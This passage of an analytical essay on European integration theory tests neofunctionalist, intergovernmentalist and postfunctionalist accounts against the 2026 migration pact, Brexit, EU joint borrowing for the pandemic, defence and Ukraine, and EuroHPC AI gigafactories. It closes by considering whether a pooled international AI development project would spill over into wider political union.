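Schimmelfennig's comparison of two cases cannot show whether costs, national alternatives or the strength of common bodies mattered most, because all three differed at once. He says that interdependence has to pass a critical threshold, but does not specify one that researchers could apply before knowing the result. He also measures public opposition mainly by how important people thought the issue was and how much they trusted the Union. Voters may object more to refugees arriving in their town than to a bank supervisor in Frankfurt, even if they consider both issues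 important.

### The migration pact of 2026

A new pact on migration and asylum began to apply on 12 June 2026. Each year, members must help countries under pressure, but they can choose whether to accept asylum-seekers, pay money, or provide staff and equipment. The minimum is 30,000 relocations and €600 million a year, and ministers treat the two figures as equivalent, at €20,000 a person. Slovakia had proposed a similar system in November 2016, after Spain and France, as well as eastern members, had rejected permanent quotas.

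The pact weakens the conclusion that the refugee crisis led to no further integration, because members now have a permanent legal duty that they did not have in 2015. But governments have accepted few people under it. Ministers cut the target for 2026 to 21,000 because the pact applied for only half the year, and pledges then fell below 9,000. Euronews' *EU to relocate just 1,283 asylum seekers in 2026* (2026) reports that only 1,283 people were expected to be relocated in the first year, 4 per cent of the minimum. According to Antena 3's *Câți migranți a primit România prin Pactul Uniunii Europene pentru migrație*, all of them were to come from Cyprus.

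Governments could also reduce their contribution by taking responsibility for people who had already moved to their territory from the country where they first arrived. This helps the frontline countries, which no longer have to take these people back. The number of relocations therefore understates how much responsibility governments share.

Members have pledged to accept more than 10,000 people for 2027, according to Cyprus Mail's *Cyprus to relocate more asylum seekers to Europe next year* (2026). The Brussels Times' *EU to finalise migration solidarity pool as six nations seek exemptions* reports that Austria, Croatia, the Czech Republic, Estonia and Poland won full exemptions, while Bulgaria will take ten people. Hungary and Slovakia had refused to contribute anything in 2026, and the Commission had not penalised them by November. For 2027 they have promised staff, equipment and technical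 support worth €9.9 million and €5.9 million respectively, according to Antena 3's *Fondul de solidaritate al UE pentru migrație*. At €20,000 a person, these amounts equal about 495 and 295 relocations.

Bargaining theory explains this design well, because governments that would not accept refugees could agree to a duty they could meet in another way. A neofunctionalist could call the pact delayed spillover, but the crisis had long passed. In 2025, 669,000 people sought asylum, about half as many as in 2015.

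### Postfunctionalism

In *A Postfunctionalist Theory of European Integration* (2009), Liesbet Hooghe and Gary Marks argue that the public and national political parties now decide how far integration goes. They say that people's views on where authority should lie reflect efficiency, the distribution of gains, and identity, none of which can be reduced to the others. Neofunctionalists and intergovernmentalists had concentrated on the first two.

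Until about 1991, most voters paid little attention to European integration and left it to their leaders. Political scientists call this a permissive consensus. After the Maastricht Treaty, the Union's decisions affected currencies, borders and welfare, and parties began to compete over them. Hooghe and Marks call this a "constraining dissensus", in which leaders have to consider how people at home will react to a European agreement.

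In the postfunctionalist account, as in the neofunctionalist one, the process begins when existing institutions no longer suit a cross-border problem. If the stakes are high, or a party sees an advantage in raising the issue, the argument moves from ministries and interest groups to elections and referendums. Opponents can then appeal to national identity and the wish for self-government, and the result may be less integration than the problem requires. The name "postfunctionalism" refers to the possibility that governments will not adopt the arrangement that works best.

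Referendums provide some of the clearest evidence. Danish voters rejected the Maastricht treaty in 1992, and French and Dutch voters rejected a proposed European constitution in 2005. Hungary's response to relocation also fits the theory. The 2015 scheme assigned 1,294 people to Hungary, a country of almost ten million, and the Union offered €6,000 for each. The government could have complied at little material cost, but it refused and held a referendum against compulsory quotas in 2016. It may have feared that a small quota would lead to larger ones, but cost alone does not explain such strong opposition.

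The euro crisis is harder to reconcile with postfunctionalism, because governments integrated further despite public opposition. Webber (2019) argues that neither postfunctionalism nor the two older, more optimistic theories adequately explain the overall direction of integration. Postfunctionalists could reply that opposition limited the euro reforms without preventing them. This reply is reasonable, but they need to say in advance when opposition will block an agreement and when it will only limit one. In *Is Liberal Intergovernmentalism Regressive?*, their 2019 reply to Moravcsik, Hooghe and Marks themselves say that the conditions under which identity becomes politically important are one of the theory's open puzzles.

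### What the theories expected of Brexit

Britain had been a member for more than 43 years when 52 per cent of voters chose to leave in June 2016. Neofunctionalists would have expected firms and officials who had built their plans around European rules to prevent this. Many large firms campaigned to stay, but they lost. The revised theory explains the result better, since Schmitter expected very dissatisfied members to withdraw, and Britain had stayed out of the euro and Schengen. The Office for Budget Responsibility, Britain's official forecaster, assumes that Brexit will reduce productivity by about 4 per cent in the long run. This figure is not directly comparable with the estimates for leaving the euro, but it suggests that a country could bear the cost of leaving the EU.

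Liberal intergovernmentalists would not have expected a government to give up easy access to its largest export market either. Moravcsik concedes that his theory does not satisfactorily explain why Prime Minister David Cameron called the referendum or why he lost it. Postfunctionalists explain the vote best, because the referendum took the decision away from the leaders and interest groups who mostly wanted to stay.

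Brexit was spillback for Britain, which withdrew from nearly every common policy. The other 27 members kept the same policies and institutions. Schmitter's categories, which describe changes in scope and level, are hard to apply to a case in which only the membership shrinks.

### The exit bargain and the partial return

Bargaining theory explains the negotiations much better than it explains the vote. The Union bought a little under half of Britain's exports, while Britain bought less than a tenth of the other members' exports, including those to one another. Article 50 also set a two-year deadline that only a unanimous decision could extend. The Union insisted on settling citizens' rights, Britain's debts to the Union and the Irish border before discussing trade, and Britain agreed. The British government estimated that settling the debts would cost up to £39 billion.

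The British parliament rejected Theresa May's agreement three times in 2019. Her successor, Boris Johnson, accepted checks on goods moving from Great Britain to Northern Ireland to avoid them at the land border with the Republic of Ireland. Britain left in January 2020 and stopped applying most European rules at the end of that year. The trade agreement that followed had no tariffs or quotas on goods that qualified as British or European, but firms faced customs paperwork and lost many rights to sell services. But Britain gained control of immigration from the Union, which its government valued highly.

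The 27 remaining governments negotiated through the Commission's representative, Michel Barnier, and supported Ireland on the border, although some British politicians had expected German carmakers to press for a generous deal. The governments shared an interest in protecting the single market, which was worth more to each of them than trade with Britain, and in showing that a country could not leave the EU and keep the main benefits. Neofunctionalists and intergovernmentalists both expect this behaviour. Postfunctionalists have more difficulty explaining why no other member followed Britain, even though nationalist parties were strong in several countries.

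Britain has since resumed some cooperation with the Union. In 2023 the two sides agreed to ease the Northern Ireland checks. Britain rejoined the Union's research programme in 2024 and agreed in 2025 to rejoin its student exchange programme from 2027. At a summit in May 2025, the two sides also agreed to negotiate a food trade deal under which Britain would follow European rules as they changed, without a vote on them. The British government still ruled out joining the single market or a customs union, or restoring free movement. Governments are resuming cooperation where the gains are clear and voters are unlikely to object, as both intergovernmentalists and postfunctionalists would expect.

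### Whether opposition changes policy or only rhetoric

Moravcsik replies to postfunctionalists that voters change policy only when they have concrete demands on an issue that can decide a general election. When they object to the Union more generally, leaders respond with speeches, symbolic concessions or delay, and continue much as before, which he calls "organized hypocrisy". For example, Irish voters rejected the Lisbon treaty in 2008 and approved it a year later. He reports that 80 per cent of the "no" voters either could give no reason for their vote or gave a decisive reason that was factually wrong or unrelated to Europe.

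He considers migration one of the few issues on which voters do change policy. In his view, governments responded to the refugee crisis by cooperating to limit arrivals, and deliberately accepted some border checks and the failure of an impractical quota scheme. The results partly support him. Mediterranean sea arrivals in 2018 were little more than a tenth of the 2015 figure, and the Union's existing policies survived. He and Schimmelfennig reach different verdicts partly because he looks at what governments achieved together, while Schimmelfennig looks at whether they strengthened common institutions.

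The refugee crisis does not clearly favour Moravcsik's theory over postfunctionalism. Moravcsik says postfunctionalists cannot be proved wrong because they attribute public opposition to both identity and practical stakes. But his own definition of issue-specific interests includes cultural values, so his theory has a similar weakness. Someone who opposes immigration to preserve a national culture could count as evidence for either theory.

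Brexit is a better test of Moravcsik's theory than the refugee crisis because he made predictions about it. Before the referendum, he wrote that Britain "would not really leave Europe" even if Leave won. In 2018 he thought it likely that Britain would in practice stay in the common market for goods, with the Union's external tariff, and said that functional policy would change little. He was right that Britain would bargain from a weak position and that no wave of similar departures would follow. But Johnson won a large majority in the December 2019 general election after promising to "get Brexit done", and Great Britain left both the single market and the customs union. Later agreements on food and research reversed only a small part of this change.

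Immigration also contradicts the pattern he expected. He thought that constitutional change would be mostly symbolic and that voters would have most influence on the concrete issue of immigration. Instead, British governments carried out the constitutional change but for several years failed to reduce immigration. They ended free movement from the Union, but then admitted many more people from elsewhere. Net migration rose from roughly 300,000 a year before the referendum to more than 900,000 at its peak in 2023, and then fell.

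## Common borrowing and defence since 2020

The migration pact let governments pay money instead of accepting refugees, and money was also what they shared most readily in the other emergencies of the 2020s. The Union borrowed hundreds of billions of euros, first to help its members recover from the pandemic and later to support Ukraine and buy weapons. Debt and defence are core state powers, the functions on which a state's authority rests. Neofunctionalists and intergovernmentalists disagree about whether this borrowing gave the Union any of that authority.

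Philipp Genschel and Markus Jachtenfuchs set out a theory of core state powers in *Beyond the Regulatory Polity?* (2014). In their account, governments can integrate such a power by regulating how each of them uses it, as when they limit one another's deficits, or by building a common capacity, such as a treasury or an army. Regulation needs little common money or staff, but each member bears its own burden of adjustment. A common capacity can spread that burden, but it visibly takes control from national governments.

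Genschel and Jachtenfuchs expect governments to prefer regulation to a common treasury or army. Exporters lobby for open markets, but few firms have a similar interest in a common treasury, so demand for one has to come mainly from political leaders, officials and voters. In disputes over taxes and soldiers, one country's gain also tends to be another's loss. In *More integration, less federation* (2016), they added that sharing these powers had consolidated older federations but fragmented the Union, because reluctant states stayed out. The euro and Schengen fit this description. The 2020 recovery fund fits less well, since all 27 members took part and it gave the Union a new capacity to borrow.

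### The recovery fund

In March 2020 nine governments, including those of France, Italy and Spain, asked for common debt to pay for the response to the pandemic. Germany and the Netherlands refused. Merkel changed her position on 18 May, when she and the French president, Emmanuel Macron, proposed that the Union borrow €500 billion and give it to the regions and industries that had suffered most. Austria, Denmark, the Netherlands and Sweden, known as the "frugal" states, wanted the Union to offer only loans.

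Suppose the Union borrows €100 billion, and a country with 12 per cent of the Union's income receives €20 billion. If the money is a grant, the country repays about €12 billion through its contributions to the common budget, so it gains about €8 billion at the other members' expense. If the money is a loan, the country repays all €20 billion and gains only a lower interest rate.

In July the leaders agreed on €750 billion in 2018 prices, €390 billion in grants and €360 billion in loans. The frugal states got larger rebates on their budget contributions. Any government could also ask the leaders to discuss a payment if it thought the recipient had missed its targets. Members later left some of the loans unused. *The European Union and the war in Ukraine* (Kirkegaard, 2025) puts the final amounts for the main programme at €359 billion in grants and €291 billion in loans.

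The southern states needed the agreement most, so bargaining theory would predict that they would concede most. They did better than in the euro crisis, mainly because Germany wanted a deal too. German industry depended on suppliers and customers in Italy and Spain, and the pandemic was not the fault of those countries' governments. The German constitutional court had also just questioned the ECB's bond purchases, which made it riskier to leave the rescue to the central bank. An intergovernmentalist can use these interests to explain Merkel's change of position, while a neofunctionalist can add that the single market and the euro had created most of them.

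Governments carefully limited the fund through its legal basis. They used Article 122 of the treaty, an emergency provision that lets the Council act by qualified majority without a vote in the Parliament. But they also had to raise the ceiling on the revenue the Union can demand from its members, which required unanimity and ratification in every country. The decision to raise the ceiling allowed the borrowing only to deal with the effects of the pandemic, ended new net borrowing after 2026 and required full repayment by the end of 2058.

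National governments wrote the spending plans, the Commission assessed them, and the Council approved them. The Commission then paid in stages as governments met agreed targets, which gave it influence over national reforms. It withheld money from Hungary and Poland until they changed rules affecting their courts. But member governments did not give the Union a tax to repay the grants. They added a national contribution based on unrecycled plastic packaging in 2021 and could not agree on larger sources of revenue, although the Commission expects repayment to cost about €24 billion a year from 2028.

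### Loans for weapons

In May 2025 the Council used Article 122 again to create Security Action for Europe (SAFE), under which the Commission borrows up to €150 billion and lends it to members for defence. According to the European Parliament's *Security Action for Europe (SAFE) through the reinforcement of European defence industry*, the loans can run for up to 45 years, with no principal due for the first ten. Components from anywhere other than the Union, its close trading partners or Ukraine can make up at most 35 per cent of a product's cost.

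Each purchase normally needs at least two participating countries, but members could buy alone if they signed the contract by 30 May 2026. National governments still made most of the decisions about what to buy. Großwald's *SAFE* (2026), a running record of the loans, reports that Poland placed 94 per cent of its contracts with domestic industry. Romania gave its largest share, €5.7 billion, to the German company Rheinmetall, and Portugal ordered Italian frigates.

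SAFE mainly offers cheaper credit. In a hypothetical case, a government that would pay 5.5 per cent on its own bonds could borrow €10 billion through the Union at 3.5 per cent and save €200 million a year. Germany can borrow more cheaply than the Union and did not apply. Kirkegaard found that countries outside the euro, which generally pay higher rates, made 55 per cent of the requests by value, although they produce less than 20 per cent of the Union's GDP.

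Poland received the largest allocation, €43.7 billion. Italy later cut its request from €14.9 billion to about €8 billion, and Hungary's new government cut its own from about €16 billion to €5.4 billion. On 29 October 2026 the Commission therefore invited all members to apply for the remaining €21.3 billion. By then 16 of the 19 participants had signed loan agreements, and 11 had received almost €13.5 billion in advance payments, according to The Brussels Times' *EU’s €21.3b SAFE loans seek defence upgrades, co-operation with Ukraine*.

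The Parliament has challenged the use of Article 122 at the Court of Justice because the procedure excluded it. It asked the judges to keep the regulation in force because it does not want to stop the loans. Eunews (2026) reported in May that the case was still pending and that the Commission would have to propose a new law under the ordinary procedure if the Council lost. The Parliament would then share control of the scheme's rules, though national governments could still choose the weapons.

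### The loan to Ukraine

The Union had also been borrowing for Ukraine, including for a €50 billion programme that began in 2024. In December 2025 the leaders considered a much larger loan based on Russian central bank assets frozen in Europe, most of them in Belgium. Belgium wanted the other members to share its legal and financial risks without limit, and they could not agree. The leaders decided instead that the Union would borrow €90 billion for 2026 and 2027.

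Of the loan, €60 billion is for defence and €30 billion is for Ukraine's budget. Peters, Przetacznik and Maes (2026), in *EU support for Ukraine for 2026-2027*, explain that many observers had thought the treaties barred the Union from buying weapons with its budget. The prohibition applies only to foreign and security policy, so the Commission based the loan on Article 212, which covers economic cooperation with countries outside the Union.

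The Czech Republic, Hungary and Slovakia agreed to let the other 24 member states proceed with the loan on condition that the three owed nothing. The 24 could adopt the loan by qualified majority, but using the common budget to guarantee it required the consent of all 27. In February 2026 Hungary and Slovakia blocked this use of the budget because of a dispute over Russian oil, although both had earlier accepted it. The Council approved it in April, the month Hungarian voters removed Viktor Orbán's government.

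Ukraine has to repay the principal only after it receives reparations from Russia. As Kirkegaard observes, no nuclear power has ever paid reparations. The Commission expects interest and related costs of about €3 billion a year from 2028. The common budget will cover these costs, with adjustments for the three states that stayed out. After ten years they would total about a third of the amount lent. If Russia never pays, the participating states will probably have to cover the principal as well.

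| | Recovery fund | SAFE | Ukraine Support Loan |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Who plans the spending** | National governments | National governments | The Ukrainian government |
| **Who approves the plans** | The Council, after a Commission assessment | The same | The 24 participating states, after a Commission assessment |
| **Who owes the money** | The common budget for grants; the borrowing governments for loans | The borrowing governments | Ukraine, if it receives reparations |
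| **Who carries the remaining risk** | All members | All members, if a borrower defaults | The 24 participating states |

On 30 October 2026 the Commission proposed splitting the second half of the loan between defence (€31.7 billion) and Ukraine's budget (€13.3 billion). The Council will make the final decision. The Kyiv Independent's *EU lays out 45 billion euro spending plan for Ukraine in 2027* (2026) reports that Ukraine has already asked for more, because it estimates its budget gap for the year at €70 billion.

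### Whether one emergency led to the next

Verfassungsblog (2025), a website on constitutional law, describes the repeated use of Article 122, from the pandemic through the energy crisis to SAFE, as a trend. By 2025 the Commission was also an experienced borrower, and governments had used their 2020 decision to raise the revenue ceiling permanently from 1.20 to 1.40 per cent of the Union's income, which left more room to guarantee later loans. Historical institutionalists would expect a temporary measure to leave behind tools that make the next one easier.

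But spillover requires the first step to create pressure for the next, not just set a precedent. The recovery fund did not create the need for ammunition or air defence. There was also an earlier precedent for this kind of lending. In 2010 governments used Article 122 to let the Commission borrow up to €60 billion against the common budget and lend it to members in difficulty, and Ireland and Portugal took such loans. SAFE is more like that scheme than like the recovery grants.

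The main novelty of the 2020 recovery fund was the use of common debt to pay for grants to members, which governments have not repeated. The Ukraine loan comes closer to this than SAFE does, because the participating states share its costs, but Ukraine is not a member. An intergovernmentalist can point out that in later schemes governments kept the features of the recovery fund that left them in control, dropped the grants, and let unwilling members stay out.

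Changes in scope and level describe this pattern more precisely than the amounts borrowed. Suppose the Union spends €1 billion a year on military research that its own officials select, then starts lending members €30 billion a year for weapons that the members select. The money passing through common institutions rises from €1 billion to €31 billion, but Union officials still decide how to spend only €1 billion. The scope of integration grows because the Union now finances arms purchases, but the level of integration in defence barely changes.

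The Commission has gained a little influence over defence because it assesses national plans for spending loans from SAFE, the EU's defence lending scheme, and can delay them. In March 2026 Hungary demanded its SAFE allocation in return for lifting its veto on the Ukraine loan, and the Commission froze the request. This gave the Commission some leverage, but only over a government that wanted the money, and it still could not tell Hungary what its army needed.

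### War and state-building

In *State-building and the European Union* (2022), R. Daniel Kelemen and Kathleen McNamara compare the Union with historical states. Rulers at war needed money and soldiers quickly, so they built tax offices, borrowed and raised armies, and many of these institutions outlasted the wars. Markets created a need for common rules and courts to enforce them. Kelemen and McNamara argue that power became most centralised where both pressures were strong. The Union grew mainly under pressure from markets, which would explain why it acquired powerful courts but neither a treasury for the euro nor a strong border force for Schengen.

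They developed this argument before Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in February 2022, so the war is close to a test of it. Kirkegaard summarises the result in his subtitle, "more money, but not more Europe". He first published the paper with Bruegel, a Brussels think tank, on 11 December 2025. He argues that the Union became Ukraine's main financial supporter while members kept control of their armies, weapons purchases and military plans.

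His explanation is that the countries nearest to Russia had both the strongest reason to rearm and the means to do it alone. The distance from a country's capital to Moscow accounts for almost half of the variation in military aid to Ukraine as a share of GDP. No country with its capital within 2,000 kilometres of Moscow had government debt above 90 per cent of GDP in 2021. With fewer than thirty countries, it is hard to separate the effect of fear from that of low debt, because the same countries tended to have both.

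The argument also explains why governments pooled some costs and not others. Suppose an air defence system costs 100. Eastern states value it at 120 and can afford it, while western states value it at 30. The eastern states will buy it alone, and the western states will benefit without paying. If the eastern states could raise only 80, the western states would have a reason to supply the missing 20. Rearmament was closer to the first case. Ukraine's financial needs were too large for any small group of states to meet, so more states had to contribute.

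Bargaining theory leads to a similar conclusion, because governments had good alternatives to a common European force. NATO already provided a military command, as it had when the plan for a European army collapsed in 1954, and governments could expand their own armies. The threat from Russia mainly strengthened existing states. Kelemen and McNamara never claimed that the Union was bound to become a state, so this does not refute them, but their theory needs to explain which level of government grows when several could respond to a threat.

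Kirkegaard judged the prospects for common debt less well. He named Ukraine as the most likely reason for more of it but saw little progress towards large-scale borrowing, and a week later the leaders agreed to the €90 billion loan. He also suggests that the war may be the first large crisis in decades to bring no meaningful institutional integration. In making this comparison, he counts the refugee crisis as a success because it led to a European border guard, whereas Schimmelfennig counted it as a failure.

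An article on lavoce.info, an Italian economics website, accepts his findings but suggests a deeper cause, which is that Europeans do not regard the Union's borders as their own and so will not share the cost of defending them. This is a postfunctionalist explanation, and the article offers no survey evidence for it. Differences in threat and debt can also explain much of this behaviour.

### Federalisation and the debate in 2026

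Madeleine Hosli, Caterina Zamparini, Oliver Price and Vahistha Jyalita are more optimistic about crises. They summarise their study in the Centre on Constitutional Change's *Why crises may induce federalization of the European Union* (2026). They define federalisation as a gradual transfer of powers to the central level or a strengthening of the powers it already has. They compare the Union's response to the euro crisis and the pandemic with the responses of Switzerland and Trentino-Alto Adige, a self-governing region of Italy.

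They find that decentralised systems can centralise authority temporarily in an emergency while their regions keep their autonomy. They conclude that the Union will probably develop stronger central institutions through further crises, unevenly and against opposition, without becoming a full federal state. The recovery fund supports their view that crises strengthen central institutions, since it gave the Union a larger role in redistribution than ever before.

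The comparison is limited because Switzerland and Italy have national governments that can tax and give orders in an emergency, while the Union had to negotiate for its money. If centralisation in such systems is temporary, centralisation during a crisis is also weak evidence of a lasting transfer of power. Both European crises in the study were or became economic, and members needed one another's money, whereas in defence the members with the most money needed the others least.

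The same difference divided governments in 2026. When Macron proposed more joint borrowing at a summit in February, the German chancellor, Friedrich Merz, refused on constitutional grounds. Hartwich (2026), in *EU is ignoring economics 101*, a column critical of common debt, notes that Merz contradicted himself, having already loosened Germany's own debt rules. But bargaining theory would predict the refusal, because Germany could finance its €83 billion defence budget alone, and joint borrowing would have made it responsible for other countries' spending. Heavily indebted members have less use for SAFE, since its loans add to their national debt.

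Governments are also reluctant to move defence spending into the ordinary budget. For 2028–34 the Commission proposed about €130 billion for defence and space, or less than €19 billion a year. In October 2026 the Irish government, then chairing the Council, cut the total to €113 billion in its draft, and Poland's defence minister called the reduction unacceptable.

The unused SAFE money has caused a more direct dispute over authority. The defence commissioner, Andrius Kubilius, hopes governments will spend the €21.3 billion on joint projects with Ukraine. Poland's defence ministry replied that the Commission has no mandate to direct the money to such projects, and asked for permission to buy American, Turkish and Korean equipment instead. The Commission's invitation only encourages cooperation with Ukraine, and its spokesman denied that this was a condition for a loan. If the Commission nevertheless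 favours joint projects when it allocates the money, it will gain some influence over what national armies buy.

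## Whether a pooled AI project would grow into a wider union

European governments already pool money and votes to build large computers for AI. Researchers have proposed going further by having several governments jointly develop the most advanced systems. Neither Haas nor Moravcsik had AI in mind when developing his theory, so what the theories imply about such projects has to be inferred from European history.

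### EuroHPC and the AI gigafactories

In 2018 the European Union and a group of governments founded the European High Performance Computing Joint Undertaking, or EuroHPC, to buy and run supercomputers. CORDIS's *Leading the way in European Supercomputing* puts its budget at €7 billion, from the Union, the participating countries and private members. EuroHPC JU's *Governing Board* lists representatives of the Commission, all 27 EU members and 12 other states, including Britain, Canada, Israel and Türkiye. The Union holds half the votes, according to ETP4HPC, an industry association that belongs to EuroHPC.

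Governments have twice given EuroHPC new AI work. In June 2024 they added "AI factories", which offer supercomputers and support to firms and researchers (IEU Monitoring, 2024). In January 2026 they added quantum technologies and much larger "AI gigafactories". A preparatory note, the Council of the European Union's *Council Regulation amending Regulation (EU) 2021/1173 as regards EuroHPC* (2025), describes gigafactories that each cost €3–5 billion and have more than 100,000 advanced chips, compared with 25,000 in the largest AI factory.

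Under *Council Regulation (EU) 2026/150* (2026), the Union pays up to 17 per cent of the cost of a gigafactory's computing equipment, and participating states must at least match that contribution. A consortium of firms and other partners pays the rest, along with the running costs. If the equipment cost €3 billion, the Union might pay €510 million and the participating states another €510 million. The Union and the states would then each get 17 per cent of the computing time, because the law allocates time in proportion to contributions.

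Most decisions about gigafactories need the Union's agreement and that of at least 55 per cent of the participating EU members, representing 65 per cent of their population. Britain and Canada sit on the board but have no vote on these decisions. Decisions on the oversight of each gigafactory need 75 per cent of all votes, and each state's votes depend on how much it pays. If the Union has half the votes here too, a government that pays more than half of the states' contribution can block a decision alone. The public funders must approve any significant change in a gigafactory's purpose, so its managers cannot expand its task by themselves.

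The Commission proposed this extension, but governments changed it considerably. They arranged to buy computing time jointly with EuroHPC, tightened the security rules, adjusted the voting rules and allowed a gigafactory to have sites in several countries. The European Parliament had only a right to be consulted, according to its *European High Performance Computing Joint Undertaking (EuroHPC)* (2025).

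All the governments voted for the final law. But in a statement attached to the Council of the European Union's *Council Regulation amending Regulation (EU) 2021/1173* (2026), ten of them, including France, Germany and Poland, complained that they had only weeks to make binding commitments and had not seen the draft agreements. According to EuroHPC JU, a government owes nothing if no gigafactory is selected on its territory. This is close to the principle of "fair return" that weakened Euratom.

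The Commission opened bidding for up to seven AI gigafactories on 30 July 2026. The Brussels Times' *EU unveils €10b plan to build 'AI Gigafactories', seeks private investment boost* reports that 18 member states had signed the joint purchasing agreement. The Union would support up to four projects with as much as €500 million each and up to three larger ones with as much as €1 billion each, or €5 billion in total. The first phase covers only €1 billion of this (4 × €100 million + 3 × €200 million). Stan (2026), in *Europe opens bidding for seven AI ‘gigafactories’*, also puts the committed money at about €1 billion. Fakti's *Construction of artificial intelligence factories at a standstill*, citing another outlet, says the rest depends on the Union's 2028–34 budget.

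Bids were originally due on 12 November 2026. On 5 November, EuroHPC JU (2026) extended the deadline for the smaller projects to 4 February 2027, so that governments could finish their budget procedures. The new deadline for the larger projects was 3 December, although El Derecho's *Bruselas amplía la convocatoria para las gigafactorías de IA de la UE* gives it as 30 December. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible, called the delay very regrettable but hoped that projects could start within a year, according to ECO's *Comissária europeia espera ver as primeiras gigafábricas de IA* (2026).

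EuroHPC offers some support for the neofunctionalist account. Its mandate has grown quickly, the Commission started the latest extension, and firms are organising across borders. TelecomTV's *Telia, Nokia form AI gigafactory alliance* describes a consortium that plans linked sites in Finland, Estonia, Latvia and Sweden. But the firms came together to bid for public money, and several have doubts about the business. The Commission had expected four or five proposals and received 77, though expressing interest required little of firms. Industry sources quoted by Fakti now say that few companies want to rent computers to train their own models.

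EuroHPC's new tasks are all in computing or quantum technology. This expansion resembles CERN's growth within physics more than the move from coal and steel to a common market. Governments have kept control of the money at each stage.

### Proposals to develop advanced AI jointly

Many people call for a "CERN for AI", but they mean different things by it. Some want a public laboratory where researchers from many countries share computers and publish their results. Commission president Ursula von der Leyen compared the EU's AI gigafactories with CERN when she announced them in February 2025, but Open Future's *The shaky sovereignty bet behind the EU’s AI Gigafactories* (2026) points out that the tender calls for a "predominantly industrial, market-driven model". A project that did copy CERN would probably stay narrow in scope for the reasons CERN did, but it could not both publish its most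 capable models and keep them from hostile governments.

The philosopher William MacAskill offers a more detailed design in Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026). He defines AGI (artificial general intelligence) as AI that can do essentially all economically useful human tasks more cheaply than people can. He models the project on Intelsat, the satellite organisation, because he thinks the United States would join only if it controlled most decisions. He calls the proposal tentative and expects many of its details to be wrong.

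The nine founders would be the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia, New Zealand, the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany. They would ban the most advanced training runs outside the project and hire one or more companies to develop AI. The United States would hold 52 per cent of the shares and votes, and the other eight founders would together hold 15 per cent. Another 10 per cent would go to countries that stopped training the most advanced models, and the project would sell the remaining 23 per cent in stages to other countries, companies and individuals.

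A simple majority would settle most questions, so the United States, with 52 per cent of the shares, could decide them alone. Major decisions, such as whether to release a model or what goals to train into it, would need two-thirds of the votes and the agreement of two-thirds of the founders. The second requirement matters more because the United States could end up meeting the first by itself. Only countries would vote, so if companies bought the whole 23 per cent and the count left out their shares, the United States would have 52 of the remaining 77 points, or 67.5 per cent. It would still need five other founders to agree.

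In a 2025 paper on "open global investment", the philosopher Nick Bostrom suggested leaving AGI to private companies. People and governments around the world could buy shares in them, with safeguards against expropriation, and the host country's government would regulate the work. This would spread ownership without pooling much authority. A foreign government that bought shares would have a claim on the profits but no veto over the host's laws, and it could sell its shares if dissatisfied. The arrangement would create little pressure for spillover, except perhaps through demand for treaties to protect investors.

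In September 2026, the United States and China announced a channel for AI incidents and a dialogue on advanced AI. Neither pools authority, so each government can still ignore what the other tells it.

### A shared cluster and its links to other policies

Suppose five governments share a computing cluster and a body that tests advanced models before release. The leading AI country pays 40 per cent of the cost, two others pay 20 per cent each, and two pay 10 per cent each. Votes are proportional to contributions, and any new task needs two-thirds of the votes. Only the leader can block a new task alone, because the other four together hold 60 per cent. Officials who want new tasks must therefore persuade the leader first, much as Liu found in other international organisations.

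The pooled project touches at least six other policy areas. In each, the strength of the functional link depends on whether governments could solve the problem without giving the common body more authority.

The cluster needs a steady supply of chips, and shortages could lead its members to buy them jointly or fund factories. Europe's response so far has been modest. EuroHPC may negotiate framework contracts for processors, and the Commission has signed letters of intent with the American firms AMD, Nvidia and Qualcomm. The Union supports chip research through a separate joint undertaking, an example of spill-around. The pressure to integrate further would be much stronger if suppliers cut members off, or if members had to stop one another from selling chips to a rival.

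A cluster of 100,000 chips draws 150 megawatts if each chip needs 1.5 kilowatts, including cooling. This could strain a local grid, but the host country can build a power station or the members can choose another site. Neither solution requires a common energy policy.

A spy who passes one country's weak security clearance checks could steal a model that belongs to all five. The governments would therefore depend on one another's vetting, much as Schengen countries depend on one another's border guards. They would probably agree on minimum standards and leave the checks to their own intelligence agencies. MacAskill includes the United States' closest intelligence partners among his proposed founders partly because they already have arrangements for sharing secrets.

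If the testing body approves a model that later causes a disaster, victims may sue the developer, the host country or the testing body. Members can divide responsibility by contract. In Europe, the Court of Justice has jurisdiction over the agreements under which consortia run AI gigafactories. The Court's history suggests that the choice of court could matter a great deal. If firms and citizens could bring cases, and national courts enforced the rulings, the judges might extend the members' obligations in ways that no government had proposed. Private arbitration between the members would be much less likely to have this effect.

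**Revenue.** Sharing computing time in proportion to contributions, as EuroHPC does, avoids any argument about redistribution. A project that sold AI services would have to divide its profits, but it could use a fixed formula, as in MacAskill's plan. Dividing the profits would matter more to fiscal policy if AI replaced so much paid work that income-tax receipts collapsed, because governments might then depend on the profits to pay for pensions and schools.

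A model that finds weaknesses in software can help both to repair computer systems and to attack them. Members could forbid military work on the shared cluster, as CERN does, and do it on national clusters instead. But each member would have to trust the others not to use their share of the computing time for weapons, so they would have a reason to accept inspections.

Most of these links are weak while each government can also build its own cluster. They become much stronger if the members ban advanced AI development outside the project. The members would then need inspectors to enforce the ban, rules for private laboratories, and a way for their armed forces to use the project's models. They might also need a common trade policy, since MacAskill would exclude uncooperative countries from AI-related trade. Such an agreement would cover many policy areas from the start, even though its only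 subject is AI.

Governments would probably foresee this, and they would have even more reason to refuse than they had over trade in services at Amsterdam.

### What the theories predict

The table applies the main theories to the five-government case and assumes that members keep their own clusters. The conditions come from the theories, but the judgements about AI are inferences.

| Theory | What spread requires | Does the case fit? | Prediction |
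|---|---|---|---|
| Revised neofunctionalism | Strong links to other policies, organised users, and officials with powerful allies | Partly: firms may organise, but most links have other solutions | Encapsulation; spread if members give up their own clusters |
| Liberal intergovernmentalism | Gains that members cannot get alone, and promises they cannot otherwise trust | More for testing than for computing | Encapsulation of the cluster and stronger testing; exit if the leader stops needing partners |
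| New intergovernmentalism | Governments willing to strengthen the existing common body | Probably not | Spill-around |
| Failing forward | A severe crisis, partial common authority, and a high cost of leaving | At first, only the partial authority | Encapsulation until a crisis; spread afterwards if leaving would be costly |
| Postfunctionalism | Little public controversy | Doubtful, given AI's possible effects on jobs and security | Encapsulation, or exit after a change of government |

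Encapsulation is the most common prediction, and it fits Hooghe and colleagues' finding that task-specific bodies seldom add policy areas. EuroHPC's growth doesn't contradict this, because AI factories, gigafactories and quantum technologies could all count as research and industrial policy.

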